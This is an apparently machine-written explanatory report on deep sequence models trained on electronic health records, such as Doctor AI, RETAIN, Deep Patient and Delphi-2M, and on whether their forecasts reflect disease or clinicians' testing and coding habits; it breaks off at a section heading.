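# Deep sequence models of patient records: whether they forecast disease or the care that was logged

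## What a patient record is and who decides what goes into it

An electronic health record stores a patient's visits, diagnosis codes, orders, test results, prescriptions and notes, each with a date. Clinicians keep it to care for patients, and hospitals also use it for billing. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have trained deep neural networks on large collections of these records. The networks take in a patient's history as a sequence of events and forecast what comes next, such as a new diagnosis, a prescription, a readmission or death. Doctor AI and RETAIN are early models of this kind, and Delphi-2M is a newer one.

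Many of the forecasts are accurate, but it is harder to tell whether they predict disease or clinicians' decisions, because the record holds only what clinicians chose to test, write down and treat. A model can forecast the record well by learning how diseases progress, how clinicians behave, or both.

### One patient, from arrival to discharge

A hypothetical 61-year-old man walks into an American emergency department one evening with pressure in his chest. The rules that shape his record are real.

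Richesson, Wiley and colleagues point out in *Electronic Health Records–Based Phenotyping* that record data exist only for people who want to see a clinician and are able to. Insurance cover and the equipment on site then affect what happens next. If the man had stayed at home with the same half-blocked artery, there would be nothing about it in his record.

A nurse takes his pulse and blood pressure. Nearly everyone who comes in gets these measurements, so we learn little from the fact that they were taken. He then has an electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity. The current US guideline, the *2025 ACC AHA Guideline for Management of ACS*, from the country's two main cardiology bodies, calls for an ECG within ten minutes in anyone with a suspected acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or unstable angina). The trace is a measurement, but the written reading beside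 it is partly a judgement, because software drafts it and physicians then edit the draft using what they know about the patient. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* examines these edits on a large scale.

The physician now orders a test for troponin, a protein that leaks out of damaged heart muscle. This adds two entries to the record. The order is there because somebody suspected a heart attack, while the number that comes back depends on the state of the muscle. The guideline recommends a second sample one to two hours later if the laboratory runs a high-sensitivity test, and three to six hours later if it runs an older one, so the gap between the samples also carries information about the laboratory's equipment.

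Most people with chest pain do not have an acute coronary syndrome, but this man does. His troponin is rising and is above the level that 99% of the reference population stay under. The physician diagnoses a heart attack and starts treatment.

*Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a hospital's list of charges for the first day of such a stay. As one would expect, it includes an ECG, two troponins, a chest X-ray, an ultrasound of the heart, aspirin, heparin and metoprolol. It also includes two blood cultures, a lactate test and the antibiotic moxifloxacin, which suggest the team was worried about infection, and furosemide, which clears excess fluid and suggests a worry about heart failure. The list contains no test results, but a reader with some medical training can still work out much of what the team feared, and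 a neural network can pick up the same pattern.

The diagnosis code is usually entered last. In the United States, a coder chooses it from what the physician wrote, following CDC's *ICD 10 CM October 1 2026 FY27 Guidelines*. The provider's statement that the patient has a condition is sufficient, whatever clinical criteria the provider used. If the physician has not settled on a cause, the coder can enter a code for the symptom. If the physician calls a condition "borderline" at discharge, the coder enters it as confirmed unless the classification has a separate entry for the borderline form, as it does for diabetes. A code therefore records a physician's opinion on a particular date. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) point out in *Biases in electronic health record data* that a diabetes code shows when a physician made the diagnosis, which may be long after the disease began. They add that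 reimbursement policy may influence the billing code more than the original reason for the visit does.

He goes home with a prescription for a high-intensity statin. *2025 Acute Coronary Syndromes Guideline-at-a-Glance* (Kumbhani, 2025) lists this drug as recommended for all patients with acute coronary syndromes, so the entry shows that a clinician made the diagnosis and followed the guideline, but it gives almost no information about his cholesterol. A prescription for a proton pump inhibitor, which protects the stomach, would reveal more about his health, because that drug is recommended only for patients at risk of bleeding from the gut.

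### From the body to the entry

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues use the term "clinician-initiated data" for entries that exist because a clinician chose to act. These include non-routine test orders, prescriptions, diagnoses, referrals and procedure orders, but not routine orders or direct measurements. They argue that a test result is never clinician-initiated, though the order for the test may be. For example, an order for a blood count is clinician-initiated if a physician enters it by hand in the middle of the night, but not if every patient on the ward gets the test at the same hour.

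The chest-pain case shows that routine care and clinical judgment can be hard to separate. Once the physician suspects a heart attack, the ECG and the troponin test follow almost automatically, but forming that suspicion takes judgment. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues concede that nobody can tell from a single charge whether expertise lay behind it, and they infer routine practice from how often a charge occurs across the population.

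The path from the body to the record runs through six links:

| Link | In the chest-pain case | What reaches the record |
|---|---|---|
| Patient state | A clot narrows a coronary artery and heart muscle starts to die | Nothing directly |
| Clinician's suspicion | The physician thinks of a heart attack | At most a line in a note |
| Order | Troponin, repeated after an hour or two | A time-stamped request |
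| Recorded value | Troponin high and rising | A number |
| Treatment | Aspirin, heparin, later a statin | Drug entries and charges |
| Outcome | Recovery, readmission or death | Discharge status, codes, later visits |

Treatment changes the patient's state, and the clinician then reassesses the patient and writes new orders. The outcome therefore depends on both the disease and the treatment. Because sicker patients tend to get different treatment from healthier ones, past treatment can distort a risk forecast, a problem usually called confounding by indication.

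This view of the record comes from George Hripcsak and David Albers, whose 2013 article on next-generation phenotyping (inferring from a record which conditions a patient has) treated the record as an indirect measure of the patient's true state. Agniel and colleagues call their account a healthcare process model. Clinicians perceive the patient's state, interpret it and write it down, and everything that affects those steps also affects the data, including staffing, opening hours, protocols and billing. This report calls the steps and everything that affects them the care process. Its effects can be large. Agniel and colleagues cite a study of clinics that received money for depression screening, in which new diagnoses in that area rose steeply, though presumably people had not become more depressed.

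Missing information in a patient record can make a sick patient look healthy. Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues (2011), in *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records*, used a New York hospital's records to repeat a well-known 1997 study of pneumonia, which had sorted patients into five classes of severity and reported the death rate in each. Among 18,715 cases, the supposedly healthiest class died at almost twice the rate of the class one step more severe. Manual review found two causes. Many of the patients did not have pneumonia, and many in the healthiest class belonged in the third class or higher. Some of these misclassified patients had arrived gravely ill and died in the emergency department, where the team had spent little time documenting symptoms, so their records made them look healthy.

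The same study also gives some reason for hope, since even the crude version roughly followed the 1997 results. When the researchers required a pneumonia diagnosis code and, for inpatients, a discharge summary, the death rates no longer differed statistically from the earlier study's, but only 1,935 cases were left. The filter also removed patients who died on arrival, which may be why the death rate in the most severe class now looked slightly too low.

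### What a sequence model does with the entries

A sequence model takes an ordered list and returns probabilities for what belongs in it. For language, the list consists of words. For patient records, as *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026) describes, developers convert diagnosis codes, laboratory values, medication orders and vital signs into a sequence of events. They then train the model either to fill in hidden entries or to predict each entry from the ones before it. This report calls the second method next-event training. The model assigns a probability to every possible next entry, and training adjusts its internal numbers to raise the probability of the entry that actually came next.

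Model designs differ mainly in how they carry the past forward. A recurrent network reads the events in order and keeps a running summary, a list of numbers that it updates at each event using the same function f: new summary = f(old summary, current event). Information from ten years ago is lost unless every update since has preserved it. Attention removes this bottleneck by giving each past event a weight according to its relevance to the current prediction. The weights add up to 1, and the model takes the weighted average of the events, so an old heart attack can count heavily even if fifty routine visits followed it. A transformer stacks many layers of attention and keeps no running summary. It needs the order or date of each event as an extra input, because a weighted average ignores order.

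None of these designs separates measurements from decisions. Next-event training rewards a model for predicting the man's statin prescription, which follows from a guideline, just as it does for predicting later heart failure.

### How researchers score a forecast

The usual score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who does not. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records* (2018), which turned whole hospital records into almost 47 billion data points, reports AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.94 for death in hospital and 0.75 to 0.76 for unplanned readmission within 30 days.

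Recall at k suits models that forecast many codes at once. The model lists its k most likely codes for the next visit, and the score is the fraction of the recorded codes that appear on the list. If the visit produces four codes and three are among the model's top ten, recall at 10 is 0.75.

A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs, so that about 10 in 100 patients given a 10% risk go on to have it. Halving all of that model's predictions would not change its AUROC, which depends only on how patients are ranked, but the predicted risks would then be half of what they should be.

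Each of these scores compares the forecast with what somebody recorded. This hardly matters when the outcome is death, but a perfect score on a diagnosis code means the model correctly forecast who would be given the code, which may differ from who had the disease.

### Disease, care, or both

The ambiguity can be written down exactly. For any next entry,

P(entry | history) = Σ P(entry | state, history) × P(state | history),

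where the sum runs over all the patient states that might lie behind the history. The last factor concerns disease: how likely each state is. For an order, a code or a prescription, the factor before it concerns care: how likely clinicians are to make that entry for a patient in that state. Training rewards a model only for getting the left-hand side right.

Suppose that 6% of a group of patients will receive a diabetes code next year, and that nobody without diabetes receives one. This could happen because 6% have the disease and clinicians find every case, or because 12% have it and clinicians find half. A 6% forecast of receiving a code is perfectly calibrated either way, even though patients are twice as likely to have the disease in the second scenario.

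The disease factor also reflects care decisions, because the patient's history includes earlier ones. A model can infer a heart problem from a troponin order even without the result. For most of the laboratory tests that Agniel and colleagues compared, the timing of the order predicted three-year survival better than the result did.

Across a whole hospital, a troponin order separates patients somebody was worried about from those nobody was worried about, and that alone raises a model's AUROC. But the physician who placed the order already knows about the worry. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues doubt that such a forecast helps with decisions, however well it scores, and they describe how it could do harm. A clinician suspects a condition with a poor outlook and orders a test. The test comes back normal, and the clinician drops the idea. The model still rates the patient as high risk because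 it gave weight to the order, and the clinician may go looking for a danger when the rating reflects only their own earlier suspicion.

Underestimating a patient's risk seems worse than overestimating it. ACC/AHA note that women with acute coronary syndromes are less likely than men to be diagnosed correctly, and more often have other symptoms alongside chest pain. Clinicians who don't suspect a heart attack don't order a troponin test, so a model that relies on orders will tend to assign a low risk to the patients whose heart attacks they missed.

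GRACE, an older risk score for patients with acute coronary syndromes, uses nearly all physical measurements and signs: age, heart rate, blood pressure, creatinine, ECG changes, cardiac biomarkers, signs of heart failure and whether the heart had stopped on admission. According to the ACC/AHA, it predicts death or another heart attack better than physicians' impressions do, at least in some groups of patients. However, they find insufficient evidence that routine use of such scores prevents cardiovascular events, so a forecast based on the patient's state still has to improve what clinicians do.

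Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest staffing and logistics as good uses for models that work from clinicians' actions. Relying on those actions is much less of a problem for an administrator planning next week's beds, who needs a count of sick patients and doesn't have to choose their treatment.

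## What Doctor AI, RETAIN, Deep Patient and later models are trained to predict

Early online versions of *Doctor AI*, by a team from Georgia Tech and the Californian health system Sutter Health, gave the aim as modelling "how physicians behave". The abstract of version 10 omits that phrase. It describes a general model for all medical conditions and medication uses, and gives the number of physicians behind the data as 14,805. The conference version (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) replaces "all" with "observed" and gives the number of physicians as 2,128.

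Doctor AI is trained to predict the codes that physicians enter at the next visit, although the later wording makes it sound more like a model of disease. In their conclusion, its developers still say that the network mimics physicians' average behaviour, and they add that doing better than the average would be more useful.

### Forecasting the next visit

Doctor AI works through a history one visit at a time. Each visit enters as a multi-hot vector, a long row of zeros with a 1 in the slot of every code that a clinician logged, together with the time since the previous visit. The network condenses the row into a shorter list of numbers and passes it, with the elapsed time, to a gated recurrent unit (GRU). This is a recurrent network that updates its running summary in two steps:

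candidate = tanh(W × visit + U × (r ∘ old summary) + b)

new summary = z ∘ old summary + (1 − z) ∘ candidate

The symbol ∘ means multiplying two lists position by position, and W, U and b are weights that training adjusts. At each visit, the network computes new values between 0 and 1 for the gates r and z. Where z is close to 1, the old number barely changes, so a trace of type 1 diabetes can last through dozens of visits for coughs and sprains. Where r is close to 0, the candidate depends almost entirely on the current visit.

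From the new summary the network produces a score for each code at the next visit and a forecast of how long the patient will take to come back. For each visit, the loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) is

loss = −Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + ½ (actual wait − forecast wait)²

The loss is a sum over all codes, where y is 1 if a clinician logged the code at the next visit and 0 otherwise, and p is the network's score for that code. The loss is large when a code that does not appear gets a high score or a code that does appear gets a low one. The scores for all codes must add up to 1, even though a visit often produces several codes, so they are best treated as a ranking, and recall at k depends only on that ranking.

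The developers trained Doctor AI on 263,706 Sutter Health patients, who averaged 54.61 visits over eight years, nearly seven a year. They merged the detailed diagnosis and medication codes into 1,778 groups. The table shows what percentage of the next visit's diagnosis codes each method predicted correctly for patients held back from training.

| Method | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
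| Logistic regression on up to five past visits | 43.2 | 54.0 | 60.8 |
| Feed-forward network on up to five past visits | 46.7 | 57.4 | 64.0 |
| The patient's own most frequent past codes | 56.6 | 67.4 | 71.7 |
| Doctor AI, best version | 64.3 | 74.3 | 79.6 |

Repeating the codes from the last visit recovered only 29.2%. Predicting the patient's own most frequent codes is a stronger baseline, which requires no training, outscores two of the trained models and stays within eight points of Doctor AI throughout. Codes recur partly because chronic diseases last and partly because clinicians enter them again at each visit. Recall counts the tenth repeat of a hypertension code the same as the first appearance of heart failure, although the heart failure is what a physician would want to know about in advance.

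For medications, repeating the last visit's codes recovered 13.8% of the codes, while predicting a patient's ten most frequent codes recovered 63.0%. People rarely change most of their drugs between visits, so the first figure is presumably low because clinicians seldom renew every prescription each time. Doctor AI again did better, recovering 68.3% with its top ten predictions.

These scores come from networks that forecast diagnoses alone or medications alone. When one network forecast both, along with the time to the next visit, recall fell to 55.0% in the top ten and 72.5% in the top thirty. It explained about a quarter of the variation in waiting times (R² of 0.25). The developers doubted that anyone could do much better from records alone, because the timing of a visit also depends on money, transport and where the patient lives, which affect the record without changing the disease.

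### Codes that are not diseases

The diagnosis vocabulary mixes disease with care. ICD-9, the coding system in these American records, includes "V" codes for contacts with the health system such as vaccinations, screening and check-ups. In one experiment, Doctor AI's developers invented a patient with 200 consecutive visits, all coded only as hypertension, and had the model predict what came next. Four of the first eight codes on its list were for care: two kinds of vaccination, cancer screening and a general medical examination. These are sensible predictions for someone who sees a doctor that often.

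The same thing happens in the examples of real patients. For one patient with an old heart attack, the developers report that the three top-ranked "diseases" were all correct, but one was a code for an encounter for "other and unspecified procedures".

Doctor AI also did better on longer histories, which its developers tested on 5,800 patients with more than 100 visits each. They suggested that the network may estimate a patient's condition better as entries accumulate, or that people with many visits tend to be sicker, and very sick people are easier to forecast. A third possibility, based on the baseline scores, is that a longer history contains more codes to repeat.

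Choi and colleagues also claim that the model can move from one institution to another without losing much accuracy. They tested this on MIMIC II, a public collection of intensive-care records, with 2,290 patients for training and 405 for testing. A network that started from the Sutter weights and continued training on MIMIC II beat one trained on MIMIC II alone by more than 10%. So the Sutter weights were a good starting point for a hospital with little data of its own. The test doesn't show that the Sutter model would have worked there unchanged, and since both institutions used ICD-9, the network could have carried over American coding habits along with facts about disease. *FairLens* (2020), a study of how to audit clinical software, treats Doctor AI's published recall as a manufacturer's claim, retrains the network on MIMIC-IV, a later collection from the same series, and compares the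 scores. It describes this as the first check a hospital expert would make.

### Tracing a forecast back to past visits

The running summary in Doctor AI makes it hard to tell which visit drove a forecast. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) addressed this with attention in *RETAIN*. They say the model "mimics physician practice" because it goes through the visits from latest to earliest, as a physician might when reading back through a chart.

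RETAIN turns each visit into a list of numbers by adding up the learned lists for its codes. Two recurrent networks then run over the visits in reverse order. One gives each visit a single weight, α, with the weights adding up to 1 across all visits. The other gives each visit a list, β, with a number between −1 and 1 for every position in the visit's list, so it can strengthen, mute or reverse parts of the visit. RETAIN multiplies each visit by its α and β, adds up the results and computes the forecast from the total using one more set of weights.

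No recurrent network touches the visit's content on the way to the output, and this lets the developers split the final score exactly. For a single outcome such as heart failure,

contribution of code k at visit j = α(j) × w · (β(j) ∘ e(k))

where e(k) is the learned list for code k and w holds the output weights. The contributions of all codes at all visits, plus a constant, add up to the score that RETAIN converts into a probability.

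Choi, Bahadori and colleagues trained *RETAIN* on almost the same Sutter population: 263,683 patients with about 14.4 million visits. The published paper calls predicting the codes at the next visit "disease progression modeling", while the version with the full appendices calls the same task "encounter sequence modeling". The second name is more accurate because the target consists of whatever clinicians documented.

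RETAIN's main experiment was to predict a diagnosis of heart failure from the preceding 18 months of diagnosis, medication and procedure codes. It compared 3,884 cases with 28,903 controls matched on sex, age and location. The model reached an AUROC of 0.87, the same as an ordinary recurrent network and well above logistic regression at 0.79. The gain over logistic regression seems to come from modelling the order of events, since the logistic regression had only counts of each code. The exact dates mattered much less, as adding the time since the first visit raised the AUROC by 0.003.

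In RETAIN, a patient counted as a case if they had qualifying heart-failure codes at three or more encounters within twelve months, and the earliest became the date of diagnosis. This rule excludes stray codes and suspected diagnoses that a clinician soon dropped. It also means that patients become cases only if they keep returning to clinicians who recognise the condition. A patient with unnoticed heart failure could serve as a control unless they were diagnosed within six months after the matched case. Because cases make up about 12% of the sample by design, RETAIN's outputs are not the risks of patients in general.

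Choi and colleagues illustrate the contributions with one patient, whose record of about a year shows skin problems, then cardiac codes for an irregular heartbeat, valve disease and narrowed coronary arteries. RETAIN predicted a 24.7% risk of heart failure, based largely on the recent cardiac codes and little on the skin codes. When the researchers reversed the order of the visits, the predicted risk fell to 9.0%, which shows that the model uses the sequence.

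The contributions describe the model's arithmetic exactly as long as α and β stay fixed. Both depend on the other visits, so deleting a code would change them too, and the resulting change in risk would not equal the code's contribution. The more important limit here is that two different explanations would produce the same weights. The patient's last visit came four days before the heart-failure diagnosis, and the cardiac codes clustered in the final visits. Those codes might have scored highly because valve disease leads to heart failure, or equally because a physician was already investigating the patient's heart and was about to record the next diagnosis.

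The developers overlook this when they discuss treatment. They added two kinds of drug for irregular heartbeat to the same record, and the forecast dropped from 24.7% to 21.7%. They suggest that proper medication can lower the patient's risk. But they only added codes to the record, so the lower number reflects how patients with those prescriptions fared in the Sutter data, including the effects of whatever led their physicians to prescribe.

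### A history without an order

Deep Patient is often listed with Doctor AI and RETAIN, although it does not process a sequence. Riccardo Miotto and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York published it in 2016. They counted how often each diagnosis, medication, procedure and laboratory test occurred in a patient's record, added a summary of the topics in the clinical notes, and combined these into one long vector. Two patients with the same entries in opposite orders would have the same vector, so the network had no information about whether a kidney problem came before or after a drug that can damage kidneys.

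Deep Patient is a stack of three denoising autoencoders. An autoencoder is trained to compress its input into a shorter list of numbers and rebuild the input from that list. In the denoising kind, the developers blank out some entries at random and train the network to rebuild the complete original. To fill in a missing diabetes code, the network has to learn which entries usually appear with one, such as metformin and repeated blood-sugar tests. Once one layer is trained, its compressed output becomes the input to the next.

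Miotto and colleagues trained the stack on the records of about 700,000 patients. They then used the top layer's output to describe each patient, and trained separate random forest classifiers to forecast diseases from that description. On 76,214 test patients and 78 diseases, it gave better forecasts than raw record data and several other ways of condensing the record. The diseases it forecast best included severe diabetes, schizophrenia and various cancers.

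Deep Patient is trained to fill in blanks in a record rather than to forecast the next visit, but this task doesn't separate disease from care either. Metformin appears with diabetes codes both because it treats the disease and because guidelines tell physicians to prescribe it. Learning that link reduces the network's training error whatever its origin. Deep Patient also counts laboratory tests without using their values, so its input shows how often clinicians ordered a test but not whether the results were normal.

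### Adding the time between entries

All three models date from 2016. Newer ones usually replace the recurrent network with a transformer, and many also predict when an entry will appear. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) built Delphi-2M by modifying GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. It has 2.2 million parameters, which is tiny by the standards of language models. They trained it on 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a research cohort of about half a million volunteers recruited between 2006 and 2010, and validated it on another 100,639.

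Delphi-2M represents a life as a list of codes, each with the person's age in days. The codes cover 1,256 possible diagnoses and death, and a diagnosis appears only the first time it occurs. The model therefore can't inflate its recall by repeating chronic codes, as Doctor AI can. The dates come from general practice, hospital admissions, cancer and death registries and the volunteers' own questionnaires. A self-reported disease doesn't need a clinician's entry, though most people presumably know they have a disease because a clinician told them.

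A language model needs to know only the position of each word. Shmatko and colleagues replaced position with age, and they stopped the model from using entries with the same date to predict one another, because the order of such entries is arbitrary. They also made the model forecast waiting times. For each possible next event, Delphi-2M outputs a rate λ, which works like the rate of an alarm clock that may go off on any day. The event whose clock goes off first happens next. The mathematics is simple if the rates are constant in between:

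P(event j comes next) = λ(j) / Λ, where Λ is the sum of all the rates,

and the average wait until something happens is 1/Λ. If one disease has a rate of 0.02 a year and another 0.06, the second has a 75% chance of coming first, and the average wait for either is 12.5 years.

The training loss adds a penalty for getting the event wrong to a penalty for getting the wait T wrong. The first is −log(λ(j)/Λ) and the second is ΛT − log Λ. In the sum, log Λ cancels, which leaves

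loss = ΛT − log λ(j)

In Delphi-2M's training loss, the term −log λ(j) rewards a high predicted rate for the event that occurred. The term ΛT penalizes the model for predicting events on days when the record contains none. This penalty is the same whether the person was well or had a developing disease that nobody had found.

Rates don't stay constant for decades, so Shmatko and colleagues added "no event" markers at random points in each record, about one every five years, to let the model update its rates when nothing else happened. UK Biobank measured smoking, alcohol and body mass index at recruitment, and participants had to be alive to be recruited, so the data contain no deaths before that moment and some after it. A model could wrongly learn from this that having these measurements recorded raises the risk of death. The researchers therefore shifted the dates of these entries at random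 by between −20 and +40 years, which they accept probably weakens the true effects as well. They also warn against reading the learned links between diseases as causes, and their audit found that the model had picked up some patterns of data collection.

Unlike Delphi-2M, models trained on hospital records learn from test orders, prescriptions and laboratory values. In *One Loss to Rule Them All*, Jing, Jeanselme and colleagues (2026) trained one such model, ORA, on MIMIC-IV (364,000 patients admitted to a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2022) and on the records of 6.7 million patients at Columbia University's medical center in New York. They treat each entry as a time, a code and, where there is one, a number, and argue that ordinary next-event training in the style of language models captures only the codes.

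Other developers had already done part of this. According to Jing and colleagues, MOTOR models the time until each code next occurs but leaves out numeric values. SurvivEHR includes them but assumes that, given the code and the patient's history, the value is independent of the timing. ICareFM keeps only abnormal measurements and omits diagnoses and procedures.

ORA's output for each code is a grid, with time intervals along one side and ranges of values along the other. A cell for troponin might stand for "within a few hours, and high". The network estimates the probability that the next troponin falls into each cell, and training raises the probability of the cell where it did fall. If no further troponin appears before the record ends, training lowers the total probability of all the cells up to that point. This lets the model learn from tests that nobody ordered, but it depends on the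 assumption that the record's end carries no information about what would have come next. That assumption looks doubtful for patients who leave a hospital's records because they recover or die, rather than because they move to another provider.

Jing and colleagues tested the approach on fifteen tasks, including predicting death in hospital, heart attack, stroke and the future values of four laboratory tests in patients with sepsis. On average, ORA was better than earlier models at forecasting whether and when events happen, and was competitive on the laboratory values, which are the outcomes closest to the patient's physiology. The baseline for those values was simply the most recent result of the same test. Jing and colleagues note that in earlier work this baseline had beaten both specialised record models and the general language model GPT-4o.

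The case for ORA is that it captures "the full observation process", meaning when things happen as well as what they are. This should make the forecasts more accurate, but it also makes the model more likely to learn the care process, because clinicians largely decide when the next troponin test appears in the record.

### What next-event training rewards

The probability of a code is, again, a sum over patient states: how likely each state is, times how likely clinicians are to log the code for a patient in that state. Suppose that two hospitals have patients with identical histories. At hospital A, 10% of them have heart failure and the clinicians code 80% of those who do. At hospital B, 16% have heart failure and the clinicians code 50%. Nobody without the disease gets the code at either hospital. Then

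hospital A: 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08

hospital B: 0.16 × 0.50 = 0.08

In both hospitals 8% of the patients get the code. If a model forecasts a probability p, its average loss on this code is

L(p) = −0.08 ln p − 0.92 ln(1 − p)

The expression does not include the share of patients who are sick, which is 10% at hospital A and 16% at hospital B. The loss is therefore the same function at both hospitals, and training on this code cannot distinguish them. Setting the slope to zero gives a minimum loss of 0.279 at p = 0.08. A model that forecast the true share of sick patients would have a higher loss, 0.281 at hospital A and 0.307 at hospital B, so training would push it towards forecasting the code instead.

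The difference matters for the patients without a code. At each hospital, 80 of 1,000 patients get the code. Among the remaining 920, hospital A misses 20 people with heart failure (2.2%) and hospital B misses 80 (8.7%). A physician deciding whether to examine an uncoded patient more closely would want to know which rate applies.

The same holds for Delphi-2M's rates. If clinicians diagnose half the cases of a disease, the rate that minimises the loss is the rate of diagnosed cases, roughly half the rate at which people fall ill. Shmatko and colleagues say the rates can be read as incidences of the model's tokens, which is correct if a token is understood as a recorded diagnosis.

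Next-event training can also reward a model for learning clinics' recording habits. Suppose a dataset covers two clinics of the same size, and 10% of patients at each have heart failure. One clinic codes 80% of its cases and the other 50%, so 8% and 5% of their patients get the code. A model that ignores which clinic a patient attends does best by forecasting 6.5% for everybody, with a loss of 0.2405. A model that infers the clinic from the style of earlier entries can forecast 8% and 5%, which lowers the loss to 0.2386. This makes it better at predicting the record, but it will also rank patients at the more thorough clinic as higher risk, although both groups are equally sick.

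A reasonable objection is that real models train on whole histories, where an illness that nobody coded may show up later. Hospital B has 160 patients with heart failure per 1,000, and hospital A has 100. If heart failure kills 20% of the people who have it within a year, coded or not, it causes 32 deaths per 1,000 patients at B and 20 at A. Deaths are recorded whatever the clinicians suspected, so the two hospitals' records no longer look alike.

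This works because the 20% came from outside the records. From the records alone, the disease could just as well be milder at hospital B and kill 12.5% of the people who have it, which also gives 20 deaths. Longer histories add more entries, each with its own unknown link between the patient's state and what gets recorded. To tell these explanations apart, a model needs outside information about at least one of those links, for example from a study that examined every patient whether or not a clinician had suspected anything. A 2026 proof formally sets out what observational records cannot separate without that information.

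## When the decision to test says more than the result

A laboratory test leaves both an order and a result in the record, so researchers can compare a simple model's forecasts from the order alone with its forecasts from the result alone.

Test orders help a forecast when clinicians test sick people more often than healthy ones, or at different times. This is called informative measurement, which means that whether and when a patient has a visit or test gives information about the patient, whatever the result.

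### Two steps before a result exists

A patient has to see a clinician, and the clinician has to order the test. For any test,

P(result exists | state, history) = P(visit | state, history) × P(order | visit, state, history)

Measurement is informative if either factor on the right changes with the patient's state.

Suppose that 5% of visitors to a clinic have a serious infection, and that physicians order a white cell count for 80% of the infected visitors and 20% of everyone else. Of 1,000 visitors, 40 with an infection and 190 without one get the test. About 17% of the tested patients are infected, compared with 1.3% of the untested ones (10 of 770). A model can learn this difference from whether the test was ordered, without seeing any results.

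Now suppose a computer fault deletes a third of those 230 results at random. The infection rate is still about 17% both among the patients whose results survived and among those whose results were lost, so a result missing for this reason gives no information about infection. A record that stores results but not orders doesn't distinguish these lost results from tests that were never ordered.

Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missing data, and *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (Gao, Albu and colleagues, 2025) gives hospital examples of each. A value lost to an equipment fault is missing completely at random. A value is missing at random if the gap depends only on information in the record. For example, intensive-care staff may record a patient's level of consciousness more often than staff on other wards, but once a model accounts for the ward,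 the gap gives no further information about the missing value. If patients decline to rate their pain because it is severe, the rating is missing not at random, since the gap depends on the unrecorded severity.

The visit step is more ambiguous. People come in because they feel ill, but also because they look after their health and keep check-up appointments. Others stay away because the clinic is too far. Agniel and colleagues cite dozens of studies in which cancer patients who lived far from a treatment centre had less screening and worse outcomes. A year without entries may mean that a person was healthy or that they couldn't get to a clinic.

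### A normal result at 4 am

Agniel and colleagues compared laboratory test orders with results in 669,452 patients who had at least one inpatient, emergency department or outpatient encounter with either of two large Boston hospitals between July 2005 and July 2006. For each patient and each of 272 types of test, they picked one test at random from that year and noted the previous test of the same type if there was one, which gave them almost 8.9 million observations. The outcome was whether the hospitals' records showed the patient as alive in July 2009.

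They first looked at whether a patient had a test, regardless of its result, adjusting for age, sex and race. Having the test was significantly associated with the odds of survival for 233 of the 272 tests. For 211 of these, tested patients were more likely to die, and blood gas tests were associated with some of the highest odds of death. Tested patients were less likely to die for the other 22, which included cholesterol and prostate tests that physicians at the two hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups.

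Agniel and colleagues examined the white cell count in detail. Infection, inflammation and leukaemia can raise it, while bone marrow failure and some cancer treatments can lower it. About a third of the patients had this test during the year, and 92.9% of those tested survived, compared with 95.0% of the whole group. The tested patients were about four years older on average, but after adjustment for age, sex and race, their odds of death were still 1.45 times as high.

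As a physician would expect, survival was higher after a normal count (94.3%) than after an abnormally low one (86.7%) or an abnormally high one (87.9%). The results were surprising when the researchers also considered when the test took place. The table compares patients who had a normal result at an unusual time for testing with patients who had an abnormal result at a more usual time.

| Timing compared | Normal count, first time | Low count, second time | High count, second time |
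|---|---|---|---|
| 4 am and 4 pm | 85.4% | 93.0% | 91.4% |
| Sunday and Wednesday | 87.8% | 87.4% | 88.8% |
| Less than a day and at least a year since the last count | 78.9% | 97.4% | 95.3% |

People with a normal blood count at 4 am were more likely to die within the period than people with an abnormal count at 4 pm. This is because physicians mostly see sick people in the middle of the night, not because the hour itself harms patients. Physicians also rarely repeat a count within a day unless something worries them.

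Much of the link between the hour of a test and survival could reflect the difference between inpatients and clinic patients, since early-morning tests come from inpatients far more often than afternoon tests do. When Agniel and colleagues analyzed inpatients separately from other patients, the setting explained some of the link but not all of it. They suggest that the schedules of clinics, laboratories and staff may also contribute. How sick a patient is compared with others on the same ward probably matters too.

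### Which tests, and how much the comparison proves

For each test, the researchers built one model from the result (its value and any high or low flag) and another from the timing (the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the previous test). Both models also included the patient's age, sex and race. The researchers did this for the 210 types of test where enough patients had two consecutive tests. For 36 of them, neither timing nor results improved on age, sex and race alone. Timing gave a better forecast than results for 118 of the other 174 (68%), or 56% of all 210.

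Timing's advantage over the result depends heavily on having two tests. When the researchers used only one test per patient, the result was the best single input for 126 types of test and timing for 118. With a pair of tests, timing was the best single input for 130 types and the result for 68. The gap between the tests was the most useful input, ahead of the latest value, and a short gap means that a clinician wanted to check again soon.

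Results still predicted survival better than timing for some tests, including lactate and both kinds of troponin, the heart-damage protein in the chest-pain case. Those values follow acute injury quite closely, so it makes sense that they would matter more than the hour of the test. For 127 of the 210 tests, the best model used both results and timing, so the two are partly complementary. Timing had a stronger advantage when the researchers predicted readmission within 30 days instead of survival, beating the result for 56 of the 70 tests where either one helped.

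These numbers don't measure how much a sequence model relies on timing. Agniel and colleagues deliberately kept their models simple, with one type of test at a time and no diagnoses, drugs or smoking history. A patient's full history may already show that the patient is in hospital with pneumonia, and a 4 am blood test then adds less to a model that has that history. Models trained only on clinicians' actions come closer to measuring the reliance on timing.

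The survival data have weaknesses too. The hospitals had no dates of death, so the study couldn't distinguish a death one week after the test from one three years later. Follow-up ranged from three to almost four years. The hospitals learned of most deaths by matching patients to a national death file, and a match can fail when personal details are missing or wrong. If matches fail more often for people with thin records, the study will have counted some of them as alive by mistake, and lightly tested patients will seem to have survived more often than they did.

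The hour of a test may reflect some biology as well as care, because some laboratory values rise and fall over the day in everyone. Agniel and colleagues accept that their study can't separate the two.

### Sicker patients have longer records

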